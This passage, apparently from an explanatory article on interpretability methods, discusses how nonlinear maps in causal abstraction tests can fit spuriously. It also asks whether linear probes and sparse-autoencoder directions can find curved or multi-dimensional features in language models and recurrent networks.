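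They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task passes this test on any network that solves the same task. The proof's main further assumptions are that different inputs always have different activations and that, for each output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The map can then work like a lookup table, identifying each input from its activation and assigning it whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it returns an activation that gives the right output.

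This also happens in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly when the map was nonlinear. With a linear map, the match improved during training, roughly as the model learned the task. That makes the linear results look more informative, but the researchers say they cannot formalize this intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task.

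Nonlinear maps are still usable if something else limits them. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, which shows that it had partly memorised its training data. The studies of circles and helices also restrict the map. A linear projection onto a circle leaves little room for a spurious fit, and the helix uses nine functions fixed in advance. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their fit directly by shuffling the numbers, and showed that it isn't flexible enough to succeed on every arrangement. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise accept that researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

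### Do linear tools find only linear features?

Restricting the tools creates the opposite risk. Csordás and colleagues warn that interpretability research is converging on methods that can only find solutions consistent with the LRH. If so, the many successes of these methods are weak evidence about how many features are linear. When a linear probe fails, the feature usually appears to be missing. A linear probe can also succeed on a feature that is represented along a curve, as one did for character counts, with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

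Linear tools can sometimes show that a feature does not fit a single direction. The day circles were found in groups of SAE directions. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress with probes and patching, partly because they were testing for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They first suspected a curve because ten features responded to overlapping ranges of counts. A curve in a small subspace produces a family of similar directions like this, each active along a different part of the curve. An onion code does not necessarily produce such a family, because different positions share the same directions.

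Replacing a linear probe with a general nonlinear one is not enough to find such codes. On the GRUs with 64-dimensional states, a linear probe and an ordinary neural network probe both failed to recover the sequence. A probe designed to work by removing one token at a time recovered it almost perfectly, but the researchers could design that probe only because they had already guessed the code from the network's gates.

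Engels and colleagues also found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They could not tell whether language models have few multi-dimensional features, whether most of these features have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.
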